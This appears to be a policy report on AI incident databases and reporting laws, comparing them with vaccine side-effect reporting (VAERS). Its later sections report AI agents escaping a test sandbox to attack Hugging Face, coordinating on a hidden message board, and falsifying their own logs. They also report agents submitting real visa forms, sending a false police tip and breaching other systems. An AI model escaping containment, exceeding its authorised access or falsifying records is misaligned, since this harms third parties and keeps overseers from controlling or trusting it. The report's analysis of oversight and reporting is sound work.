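To stop companies from tagging every unflattering record, the AIID could borrow the test for material inaccuracy and put the burden of proof on the objector. Someone other than the editor who wrote the record should hear appeals. Because the AIID has only two editors, that person would probably be a board member or an outside volunteer.

Using the same identifier for each event in the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM would also let analysts easily remove duplicates and measure how much the collections overlap. The databases' maintainers would need to agree on where one incident ends and the next begins, which is harder for a benefits scandal than for a software fault.

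Copying the right of first refusal for AI incidents would be a mistake. If AI companies decided first which of their failures counted as incidents, few victims could prove them wrong. The right is tolerable for software flaws because an outsider who disagrees with the maker can often run the program and demonstrate the fault, but this is rarely possible with AI incidents. A chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day, the company may have replaced the model, or it may be the only one with the logs. A rejected job applicant cannot rerun the hiring system.

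The same difference makes floods of AI-written reports more dangerous to an incident database. An AIID editor cannot test whether a private conversation with a chatbot took place as described, whereas the curl team can test a suspicious report against the code. Requiring an independent source would keep out many invented reports, but it would also exclude real victims whose stories no journalist has covered.

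SaferProducts.gov also has protections that a small non-profit cannot give itself. Federal law specifies what the Commission must publish and when, and government lawyers defend its decisions. The Company Doe ruling gives the AIID only limited help against legal threats, because it concerns secrecy in court and a company may get what it wants from a threatening letter without suing.

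## Vaccine side-effect reports: what an open register can prove

SaferProducts.gov gives manufacturers time to object before it publishes a complaint. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which holds reports of health problems after vaccination since 1990, accepts almost any report. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) run it as an early-warning system and use other data to check which warnings are real. AI incident databases could work the same way, but only for harms that can be checked against other data.

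### What VAERS accepts and checks

Anyone can file a report, including patients, relatives, doctors and manufacturers. Federal law requires health-care providers and manufacturers to report certain events. Nobody has to show, or even believe, that the vaccine caused the problem. According to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, most reports concern mild effects such as a sore arm or a fever, and investigators find that most reported events have no connection with vaccination.

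If a report describes a death, a hospital stay, a permanent disability or another serious outcome, staff ask for more information, such as medical records. They may also review reports that look fabricated before adding them, according to CDC's *About VAERS and the Collected Data*. Knowingly filing a false report is a federal crime, but some false reports still get through. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees both agencies, describes one that would still be in the database if its author had not removed it.

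The operators warn that the number of reports is not evidence that a vaccine caused a problem, or of how common or severe the problem is. They usually don't know how many people received a vaccine, though they did for the Covid-19 vaccines. They also receive reports of only a small fraction of actual side effects, and the fraction varies with the harm. According to HHS's *Guide to Interpreting VAERS Data*, few people report a sore arm, while serious and unexpected illnesses are probably more likely to be reported, especially soon after an injection.

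Duplicates are a problem here, as they are in the OECD's monitor, AIM. Until May 2025 the public files contained only the first report for each patient, vaccine and dose. They now also include later reports on the same event, so the files have grown without any new events.

### Fifteen reports and a real danger

In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In earlier trials, five of about 10,000 infants given a rotavirus vaccine had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel slides into another, as had one of about 4,600 infants in the comparison groups. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but it gave officials a reason to watch for the condition.

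VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield by early June 1999, compared with four after all other vaccines in the previous eight years. By 7 July it had received 15. Twelve of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

The count alone was not alarming. In CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, officials compared it with the number of cases they would expect by chance. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and the normal rate was 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year. The expected number in the week after a dose was therefore

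1,500,000 × (1 ÷ 52) × (51 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 15.

VAERS had only 11 such cases from the same period. If doctors had reported half of the cases, the true number would have been about 22, well above 15. Nobody could tell from the reports which number was right.

Officials therefore turned to sources that recorded which infants had received the vaccine. At Kaiser Permanente, a health-care provider in northern California, the rate of intussusception in the week after a dose was about seven times the rate among unvaccinated infants. That figure was based on a single case, so it proved little by itself. Early data from Minnesota showed a similar rate. On 16 July the CDC recommended postponing further doses while larger studies went ahead.

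*Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (Iskander, Haber and colleagues, 2004) describes the larger studies that confirmed the danger. One compared 429 infants who had the obstruction with 1,763 similar infants who did not. The other followed 463,277 children, of whom 56,253 had received RotaShield. The risk three to seven days after the first dose was 37 times the normal risk in one study and 30 times in the other. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999.

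VAERS relies on a two-stage process. An unusual pattern in open reports, called a signal, suggests that a product may be harmful. Researchers then test the signal with a second source that records who was and was not exposed to the product, whether or not anyone reported a problem. The open reports can be incomplete and partly wrong, as long as they help researchers identify the right question to test.

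RotaShield was a favourable case because the obstruction was distinctive and came soon after the dose. Iskander and colleagues note that conditions with a slow or delayed onset are much harder to investigate. Many of the harms that AI incident databases miss, such as dependence on a chatbot, develop this way.

### Reported deaths after Covid-19 vaccination

On 5 May 2021 the Fox News presenter Tucker Carlson told viewers that 3,362 people had "apparently died after getting the COVID-19 vaccine", or roughly 30 a day. He added that VAERS listed more deaths after these vaccines than after all others combined in more than a decade, according to Science Feedback. An Instagram post then claimed that the vaccines had killed 3,362 people, according to Full Fact's *Covid-19 vaccines haven’t caused 3,362 deaths in America* (2021). The figure was roughly the number of reported deaths, from any cause,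 among people who had recently had a Covid-19 vaccine. PolitiFact rated Carlson's claim false.

The comparison with other vaccines was misleading because the reporting rules differed. Health-care providers had to report every death after a Covid-19 vaccination, whatever they thought caused it. The CDC told AFP, in a fact check that BOOM republished, that no such rule applied to other vaccines.

The first people vaccinated also included many who were old and ill. *Mortality Rate and Characteristics of Deaths Following COVID-19 Vaccination* counted 55 reported deaths among the first 6.7 million people vaccinated, and 37 of the dead had lived in long-term care facilities. That is about 53 reported deaths per million vaccinated residents, compared with three per million among other vaccinated people.

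Even 55 deaths is hard to interpret without a comparison. Before the pandemic, just under 9 in every 1,000 Americans died each year. At that rate, about 1,100 people in a group of 6.7 million would die every week. VAERS had evidently received reports of only a small share of the deaths that followed vaccination, despite the rule, so its count would have been compatible with either a harmless or a dangerous vaccine.

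*COVID-19 Vaccination and Non–COVID-19 Mortality Risk* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used health records to compare 6.4 million vaccinated and 4.6 million unvaccinated people. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the risk of dying from causes other than Covid-19 was 46–69% lower among the vaccinated, depending on the vaccine and dose.

A Covid-19 vaccine is unlikely to prevent that many other deaths. A more likely explanation is that people who were already dying got vaccinated less often. A French study, *COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination and 4-Year All-Cause Mortality Among Adults*, had a similar problem. Deaths from external causes, which include accidents, were 37% lower in the six months after a first dose than in the comparison periods. So a second source can have its own biases. These two sources are good evidence against a large rise in deaths, but they could miss a very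 small one.

For very rare harms, investigators can examine the medical records of each case. In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's vaccine centre, told staff in a memo that Covid-19 vaccines had caused at least 10 of 96 child deaths reported to VAERS. BioSpace reported that the agency's own review, dated a week later, classified two of the deaths as probably caused by vaccination, seven as possibly and none as certainly. *Manufacturing a scandal*, an opinion piece from the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre, CIDRAP, argues that the review does not support Prasad's memo, but accepts that fatal heart inflammation after these vaccines is "rare but real". Staff could identify the two probable cases only by investigating the reports one by one.

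Warnings have not stopped people from using the raw counts. A recent review article, *Toxicological Vulnerabilities and Emerging Safety Signals in Modified mRNA Vaccine Technology*, repeats Carlson's comparison with newer figures. In March 2026 the FDA began to show VAERS data on a public dashboard, which opens only after users acknowledge a list of limitations. In *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, Fiscus still expects the dashboard to lead to more unsupported claims of vaccine injury. Publishing counts by company in AI incident databases will probably lead to unsupported claims about those companies too, however clear the disclaimers are.

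### Publicity, lawsuits and payment

In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper, since retracted, that suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Motta and Stecula (2021), in *Quantifying the effect of Wakefield et al. (1998) on skepticism about MMR*, estimate that VAERS immediately began to receive about 70 more MMR reports a month. They found no clear rise for Hib, another childhood vaccine, which Wakefield's paper had not mentioned, so a general change in reporting habits is an unlikely explanation.

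The immediate jump of seventy reports a month comes to about 840 a year, which is less than half of the increase in yearly MMR reports, from under 2,000 before the paper to over 4,000 by 2004. Lawsuits may explain some of the rest. *Vaccine adverse event reporting system reporting source* (2006) searched the reports for signs of litigation and found them in many of the recent reports about autism. Most recent reports about thimerosal, a preservative in some vaccines, were also related to lawsuits.

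Publicity can also bring out real cases. By the end of 1999, VAERS had 112 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, up from 15 in early July, and medical records or the infants' doctors confirmed 98 of them. A sudden rise in reports after news coverage may therefore reflect real cases, but the numbers before and after the coverage are not comparable.

Paying for reports could have a similar effect. In October 2026 HHS announced a proposal to pay physicians for filing VAERS reports. CIDRAP's opinion piece *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries* objects that this would increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not actual injuries rise. Payment might still help VAERS detect rare problems sooner, but a later increase in reports would be weak evidence that vaccines had become more dangerous.

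### The proportional reporting ratio

Analysts often look for signals without knowing how many people used a product. They sort all reports into four groups to check whether a harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that product.

| | Reports of harm X | Reports of other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Product A | a | b |
| All other products | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio is

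[a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)].

Here a is the number of reports of harm X for product A, and b is the number of reports of all other harms for product A. The counts c and d are the corresponding numbers for all other products. The numerator is harm X's share of the reports on product A, and the denominator is its share of the reports on all other products. A ratio of 1 means the shares are equal.

If twice as many people use product A, both a and b should double, which leaves the ratio unchanged. The same happens if people become twice as likely to report every kind of harm from product A. But the ratio changes if they become more likely to report harm X and no more likely to report other harms.

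As an invented example, suppose that harm X makes up 30 of 200 reports on product A and 50 of 1,000 reports on other products. The ratio is

(30 ÷ 200) ÷ (50 ÷ 1,000) = 0.15 ÷ 0.05 = 3.

Now suppose that a television documentary had tripled the reports of harm X for product A. Without it, there would have been 10 such reports instead of 30, and 180 reports on product A in total. The ratio would have been

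(10 ÷ 180) ÷ (50 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.1.

Almost the whole signal came from the documentary, but an analyst who had only the four totals could not know this.

The ratio can also hide a real danger. If the documentary had instead prompted 200 extra reports of another harm from product A, harm X would make up 30 of 400 reports, and the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.5. A product that doubled the risk of every harm would have a ratio of 1.

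Analysts can look for distortion by checking who filed the reports. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* did this with the FDA's reports on medicines, using a closely related measure, the reporting odds ratio, (a/b) / (c/d). The ratio linking tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug, to the death of bone tissue was 157.9 in all reports but 6.3 in reports from health professionals. Lawyers had filed 84.5% of the 7,027 cases. Lawsuits had therefore greatly inflated the ratio, but the lower figure is still a signal, so there may be a real problem.

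Using several statistical methods does not remove the bias that publicity can introduce into reports. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome*, which covers 21 years of VAERS data, counted a signal only if all four of its methods detected it. These methods used the same reports, so publicity could distort all their results at once. According to the study, such data cannot establish how common a condition is or what caused it.

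### Signals from AI incident records

An analyst could calculate the same ratio from AI incident records, but would have to choose the comparison carefully. Self-harm will make up a larger share of records on any popular chatbot than of records on AI in general, because the general records include systems that don't converse with users, such as driver-assistance software. Comparing one chatbot with other chatbots would be more useful.

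There would then often be too few records. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had only six individual cases of chatbots and self-harm for 2025, so adding or removing one could change the result substantially. AIM has more records, but the analyst would have to remove duplicates first, since Adam Raine's death alone may account for five records. Excluding every record that came from a lawsuit would be too crude, because it could also remove real deaths.

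AI databases are also slower to pick up a signal. Ten families or doctors could each report a case of bowel obstruction to VAERS without any press coverage, whereas similar failures of an AI product would normally reach the AIID only if journalists, courts or regulators had made them public. Accepting private reports would help, though editors would need to keep them separate from records with independent sources.

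Testing a signal is even harder, because it requires data on people who used the system and were not harmed. How much of this data exists depends on the type of harm.

| Harm | Possible second source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car crashes | Compulsory crash filings, combined with miles driven | Mileage comes from the companies or from estimates |
| Chatbot responses to users in crisis | Platform data on conversations | The company controls access |
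| AI scams, fake nude images, compulsive chatbot use | Surveys of random samples of people | People may hide the harm or not know that AI was involved |
| Biased hiring or lending software | Records of every decision, including rejections | Outsiders can rarely obtain them |
| Damage to public debate | None for the harm as a whole | Almost everyone is exposed |

Self-driving cars come closest to the vaccine model. Analysts can compare their crash rate per mile with that of human drivers on similar roads, provided they count the same kinds of crash for both.

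Platform data could show how often chatbots respond badly to people in crisis, and existing estimates of chatbot exposure already rely on OpenAI's figures. But they could not easily show whether a chatbot made anyone more likely to attempt suicide. People in distress may turn to chatbots more often, so heavy users could have more crises even if the chatbot had no effect. Researchers would need to know how users were doing before they started using the chatbot, and to record which version of the model each person used, since a company can change the model at any time.

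Surveys work best for harms that people notice. A survey of pupils could count those who had found fake nude images of themselves, including those who never told a teacher. A survey of job applicants could not count those whom a biased program had rejected, but researchers could count them from the employer's records. If the employer deleted those records, there may be no second source.

Other harms have no second source because nobody can identify an unexposed group. If recommendation software makes a whole country's politics angrier, people who never use the platform are affected too. An experiment that changes the feeds of randomly chosen users can measure the effect on those users, but not the effect on an election or on what newspapers cover.

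Some failures happen entirely inside a company, and only the company's logs show what its AI agents did and how often. An incident record can still give a regulator or a court good reason to ask for those logs. The logs might establish what happened in one case, as medical records did for some of the reported child deaths, even if nobody can calculate a rate.

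## Incident counts in policy and the laws that require reporting

An incident record can give a regulator reason to investigate one product, but policy documents often cite the total number of records. Whether a total is sound evidence depends on the claim. One reliable record can show that a chatbot contributed to a suicide. An analyst needs a trend over time to show that such deaths are becoming more common, and a rate, such as deaths per user, to show that chatbots are becoming more dangerous.

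### What the AI Index count can support

Several publications repeat a count from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI by a Stanford University institute. The report gives 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024. It also cites AIM, where incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026. Stanford HAI concludes that both databases "show a consistent and sharp increase in reported AI incidents".

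This is accurate as a statement about records, and Stanford HAI acknowledges the AIID's coverage bias. But measuring even a trend in records requires consistent counting, and both databases have changed how they find or classify incidents. Stanford HAI explains in one footnote of the Index that it relies on the AIID because its records are stable, and warns in the next that the totals for past years keep changing.

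Stanford HAI also uses the count to support the broader claim that responsible AI is not keeping up with AI's advances and deployment. This is closer to a claim about a rate, and the count could rise by 55% while AI became safer per use. A United Nations University summary of the Index repeats the two figures alongside the claim that trust in AI lags behind its test scores. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) republishes the AIID series from an earlier edition of the Index. All three publications rely on the same records.

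The Index also includes a survey, run with the consultancy McKinsey, that doesn't rely on news coverage. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of the organisations surveyed reported AI incidents. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Incidents apparently became more frequent in affected organisations, but no more widespread. The survey excludes China and any incidents that respondents didn't notice or didn't want to admit. It also covers failures inside organisations, whereas many AIID incidents are deepfake scams against the public, so the survey results and the AIID counts can both be accurate.

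Some policy arguments don't need incident counts. Mengesha and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts, to support the statement that malfunctions and malicious use "continue to cause documented harm". A few well-documented cases would establish that. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a US government presentation, quotes the administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for preparations to limit the damage if AI systems fail. The argument for such preparations requires only that a serious failure is possible.

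### An insurance index that points the other way

The insurance industry has used AIID data to argue almost the opposite of what a rising incident count suggests. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) examined whether the most advanced AI was becoming more reliable per use, much as road-safety researchers count deaths per mile driven. They had no direct measure of incidents or use, so they combined several partial measures.

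Their incident index has four parts: AIID incidents that involve generative or advanced AI, lawsuits over such systems, and two sets of figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about abuse of their products. Their usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, the number of messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on AI models, which gets double weight. They divided each series by its 2023 value, where they had one, and averaged the results.

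By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19.26 times. The ratio between them was therefore

3.77 ÷ 19.26 ≈ 0.20,

so incidents per unit of use appeared to have fallen by about 80%.

The AIID data make this fall look larger because the relevant AIID incidents only about doubled over the two years, while the incident index without them rose to 5.94 times its 2023 level. Without the AIID incidents, the ratio would have been 0.31, a fall of 69%.

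Trout and colleagues acknowledge two biases in the AIID that work in opposite directions. Growing public interest in AI leads to more reports. But as AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering every failure, so the database misses a growing share. The researchers suspect that this underreporting "heavily dominates". If they are right, part of the apparent improvement comes from journalists covering a smaller share of failures.

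Underreporting would have to be very large to explain the whole fall. If the true rate of incidents had stayed the same, the share captured by the combined sources would have fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level by 2025. The AIID's share would have fallen even further. Its incident count roughly doubled while business spending on AI models grew 25-fold, so if it had captured 10% of incidents in 2023, it would have captured about 0.9% in 2025.

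Two editors could not have recorded 25 times as many incidents even if 25 times as many had occurred. When use of a technology grows much faster than a database's capacity to record incidents, recorded incidents per use will fall whether or not the technology improves.

As a check, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio without each series, and then without each pair of series. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. This check protects against one or two faulty series, but not against a bias that most of them share. The company figures also don't measure harm itself. They include banned accounts and removed content, so they rise when a company gets better at catching abuse.

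The researchers call their conclusion directional, not definitive, and warn that a falling ratio does not measure how severe the incidents are. They also argue that the worst incidents are becoming more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. An insurer could lose more money on fewer incidents. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in whether AI risks are insurable. The AIID's executive director is one of many co-authors.

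In Stanford HAI's figures, AIID incidents rose 55% from 2024 to 2025, while the usage index grew about 4.4-fold a year. On that basis, incidents per use fell by roughly two-thirds. The comparison is loose, because the 362 incidents include self-driving cars and other systems outside the usage index. But someone could easily cite the same records to argue that incidents are rising or that they are falling relative to use.

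To improve the data, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers pool their claims with public reports in a shared database and that the law require companies to disclose severe incidents. The claims data would not depend on news coverage, but it would include only insured losses.

### Who must report, and to whom

Several governments already require some AI companies to report incidents. The main rules differ in whom they cover and what they count.

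| Rules | Who must report | What counts | To whom, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days |
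| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Almost the same as in California | A new state office, within 72 hours |
| US federal guidance of October 2026 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Control incidents and near misses | Three federal agencies |

The EU defines a serious incident as one involving death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 is the only rule in the table aimed at ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring software, rather than only at the most advanced models or agents. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the definition still leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

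SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers a handful of companies. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and few companies had publicly disclosed passing that threshold when it was signed, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025). Companies have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each violation of the law can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

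Legislators narrowed the California bill before passing it. An analysis for the California Assembly lists concessions to opponents, including removing independent audits and raising the revenue threshold for "large" developers from $100 million to $500 million. Legislators also limited the duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. An earlier version of New York's bill would have required reports of incidents that had only the potential for serious harm. The final version uses essentially California's definition, as does a similar law in Illinois, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

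None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the individual reports they receive. In the EU, reports under the two articles go to different bodies, which have no duty to combine them. California's SB 53 includes formal legislative findings to justify limits on public access to official records. The public databases may therefore gain nothing from these reports, as with OpenAI's report to the European Commission about the German wiki.

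### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The case is a useful test of the reporting laws because its facts are unusually well known and all the frontier AI laws are meant to cover OpenAI.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, for which OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking other computers. The models were in an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service for fetching software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and attacked Hugging Face in search of the test answers. They carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

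Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own test until days after Hugging Face had stopped it. So the first public account came from the victim, and it was not the result of an AI reporting law.

A deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, and the models had escaped during a safety evaluation, a circumstance that KQED notes the law excludes. A spokesperson for the office said SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier, broader bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would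 have covered the breach.

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. The Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach, because it does not obviously fit the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU's code of practice for these models sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm.

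If New York's law had been in force, it probably would not have required a report either. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition the three states share.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly define an incident by its consequences, so an agent can defeat every safeguard without triggering a report if nobody gets hurt. A count of California's reports might therefore show no AI failures for a summer in which agents from several leading companies entered other organisations' systems without permission. The AIID's definition is broader than the laws' and includes near harm.

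Companies may also not report everything they should. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If the state receives no reports, the public cannot tell whether there were no critical incidents or companies failed to report them.

### The federal process begun in October

The US government has chosen a definition based on what the AI does. In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period will run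 until about mid-February 2027.

The task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for companies to report incidents. A day later, CISA, the National Security Agency and the federal standards agency, NIST, published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer (2026) explains the guidance's main terms in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

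A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's safeguards, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It does not include events in which an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly qualify. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. In another example, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August. The State Department processed none of them. An event like this could reveal a lot about how agents fail, yet it would be far below California's threshold.

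But companies don't have to follow the guidance. Despite the task force's stern statements, no US federal law clearly requires a company to report when its agents escape. In November the task force also discussed how to get critical industries to report AI-powered cyberattacks by outsiders, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026).

### Deadlines that start at discovery

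A reporting deadline is only useful if the company notices the incident. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months, but most of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so Anthropic could have met a similar deadline despite the delay.

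This gives companies an incentive to monitor their agents less, because those that monitor closely will have more to report. Requiring companies to keep and review logs would help more than shortening the reporting deadline.

Other delays happen after discovery. When an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted it should have shared its early findings before its internal investigation finished. Google took almost two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. A reporting deadline could have shortened both delays if the law covered such incidents.

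### The case for independent investigation

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, uses the Hugging Face breach to argue that a duty to report is not enough. It notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from outside researchers, government testers, the companies themselves and the firms that AI agents had breached. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, so the brief concludes that those laws have important gaps.

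GovAI recommends that the laws also cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. This change would have brought the Hugging Face breach within California's law. GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, rules on which data developers must preserve, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, and checks that companies fix the failures they report.

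The investigation of the breach supports the case for independence, because OpenAI helped decide which questions the investigators could ask. The company voluntarily gave outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research access to its records. They found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board, that about 700 had joined the attack, and that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. But according to Mission Local, the researchers could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

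Even an honest company could submit an inaccurate report if its agents had altered the evidence, for example by adding false log entries. The federal guidance recommends logs that are hard to tamper with, and GovAI's proposed rules on preserving data would serve a similar purpose.

GovAI's proposals would help the public databases less. The brief recommends sharing lessons across the industry, but none of its seven recommendations is for a public register. A report shared between companies might help Anthropic avoid a mistake OpenAI had made, while the AIID's editors might still have to rely on press coverage.

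### Harms beyond frontier models

Matias and Zhang (2026), researchers at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that laws like New York's cover too few systems. They object to thresholds based on the computing power used in training, because a smaller model can do more damage than a larger one if someone lets it control a computer or spend money. They would instead consider how independently a system acts, where it is used and which tools it has.

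Matias and Zhang also point out that developers cannot see what happens to models that anyone can download. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If criminals released one, the model's developer might first learn of it from the news. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from every company involved in building and deploying a system.

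The incident databases support their argument. Most of the recorded harms have little to do with a frontier model escaping a test, and many are malicious uses that nobody has traced to a particular company's system. A perfect reporting law for frontier developers would miss most of these harms, as well as those caused by a hospital's faulty transcription tool or a landlord's biased screening program.

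A wider duty to report would be hard for many of the thousands of businesses that use AI, because they have no staff who could tell an AI failure from an ordinary software fault. Matias and Zhang suggest lowering the cost of reporting and developing common standards, and they warn that New York's law may encourage some companies to avoid reporting. Standards would also have to settle how to count incidents. The Hugging Face breach could count as one incident, as 700 if each agent that misbehaved is counted, or as 17,000 if each unauthorised action is counted.

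### Confidentiality and narrow duties

Companies have good reasons to want some reports kept confidential. Hoefer notes that a candid report may reveal which safeguards failed and what the engineers knew at the time. That would help other developers prevent a repeat, but it could also help someone suing the company. If every report might become evidence in court, lawyers will edit them carefully and engineers may write less down. A detailed report could also show attackers how to exploit a flaw before the company has fixed it.

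GovAI proposes trials of "safe harbor" arrangements, which give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. Trout and colleagues propose an anonymous, voluntary database at NIST, modelled on NASA's aviation safety reporting system. In November the US task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report voluntarily, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website.

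Companies should give something in return for legal protection when they report incidents. Agencies could reasonably reserve that protection for companies that report promptly, preserve their logs and tell the people affected. Fischer and Presta argue that companies already bear little responsibility when their agents hack someone, because the main US hacking law requires proof of intent. A company with little to fear from prosecutors may not need much more protection to report, although it still risks civil lawsuits and fines from other regulators.

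Others argue that reporting duties should stay narrow. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for focusing on demonstrated risks and following existing standards. The field has not agreed on what counts as dangerous behaviour by an AI, so the foundation thinks the reports should first give legislators the information they need to improve the law. A narrow duty is also cheaper, and it protects regulators from receiving more reports than they can handle, as has happened to the people who review software flaws.

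The weakness in this argument is that a law only produces information about incidents it covers. If SB 53 excludes the Hugging Face breach, legislators will not learn from its reports how agents escape from tests. As a compromise, they could keep the list of companies short but require those companies to report near misses, perhaps in a few lines unless a regulator asks for more. This would add little work for small businesses, though it would not address the harms that concern Matias and Zhang.

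Confidentiality and public records are also easier to combine than they appear under current laws. A regulator could publish a short notice of each incident, giving the date, type of system, harm and company name, and keep the technical details private until the company has fixed the flaw. AIID editors could cite the notice like any other official document. Analysts would then have to allow for a sudden rise in recorded incidents at the companies that must report.
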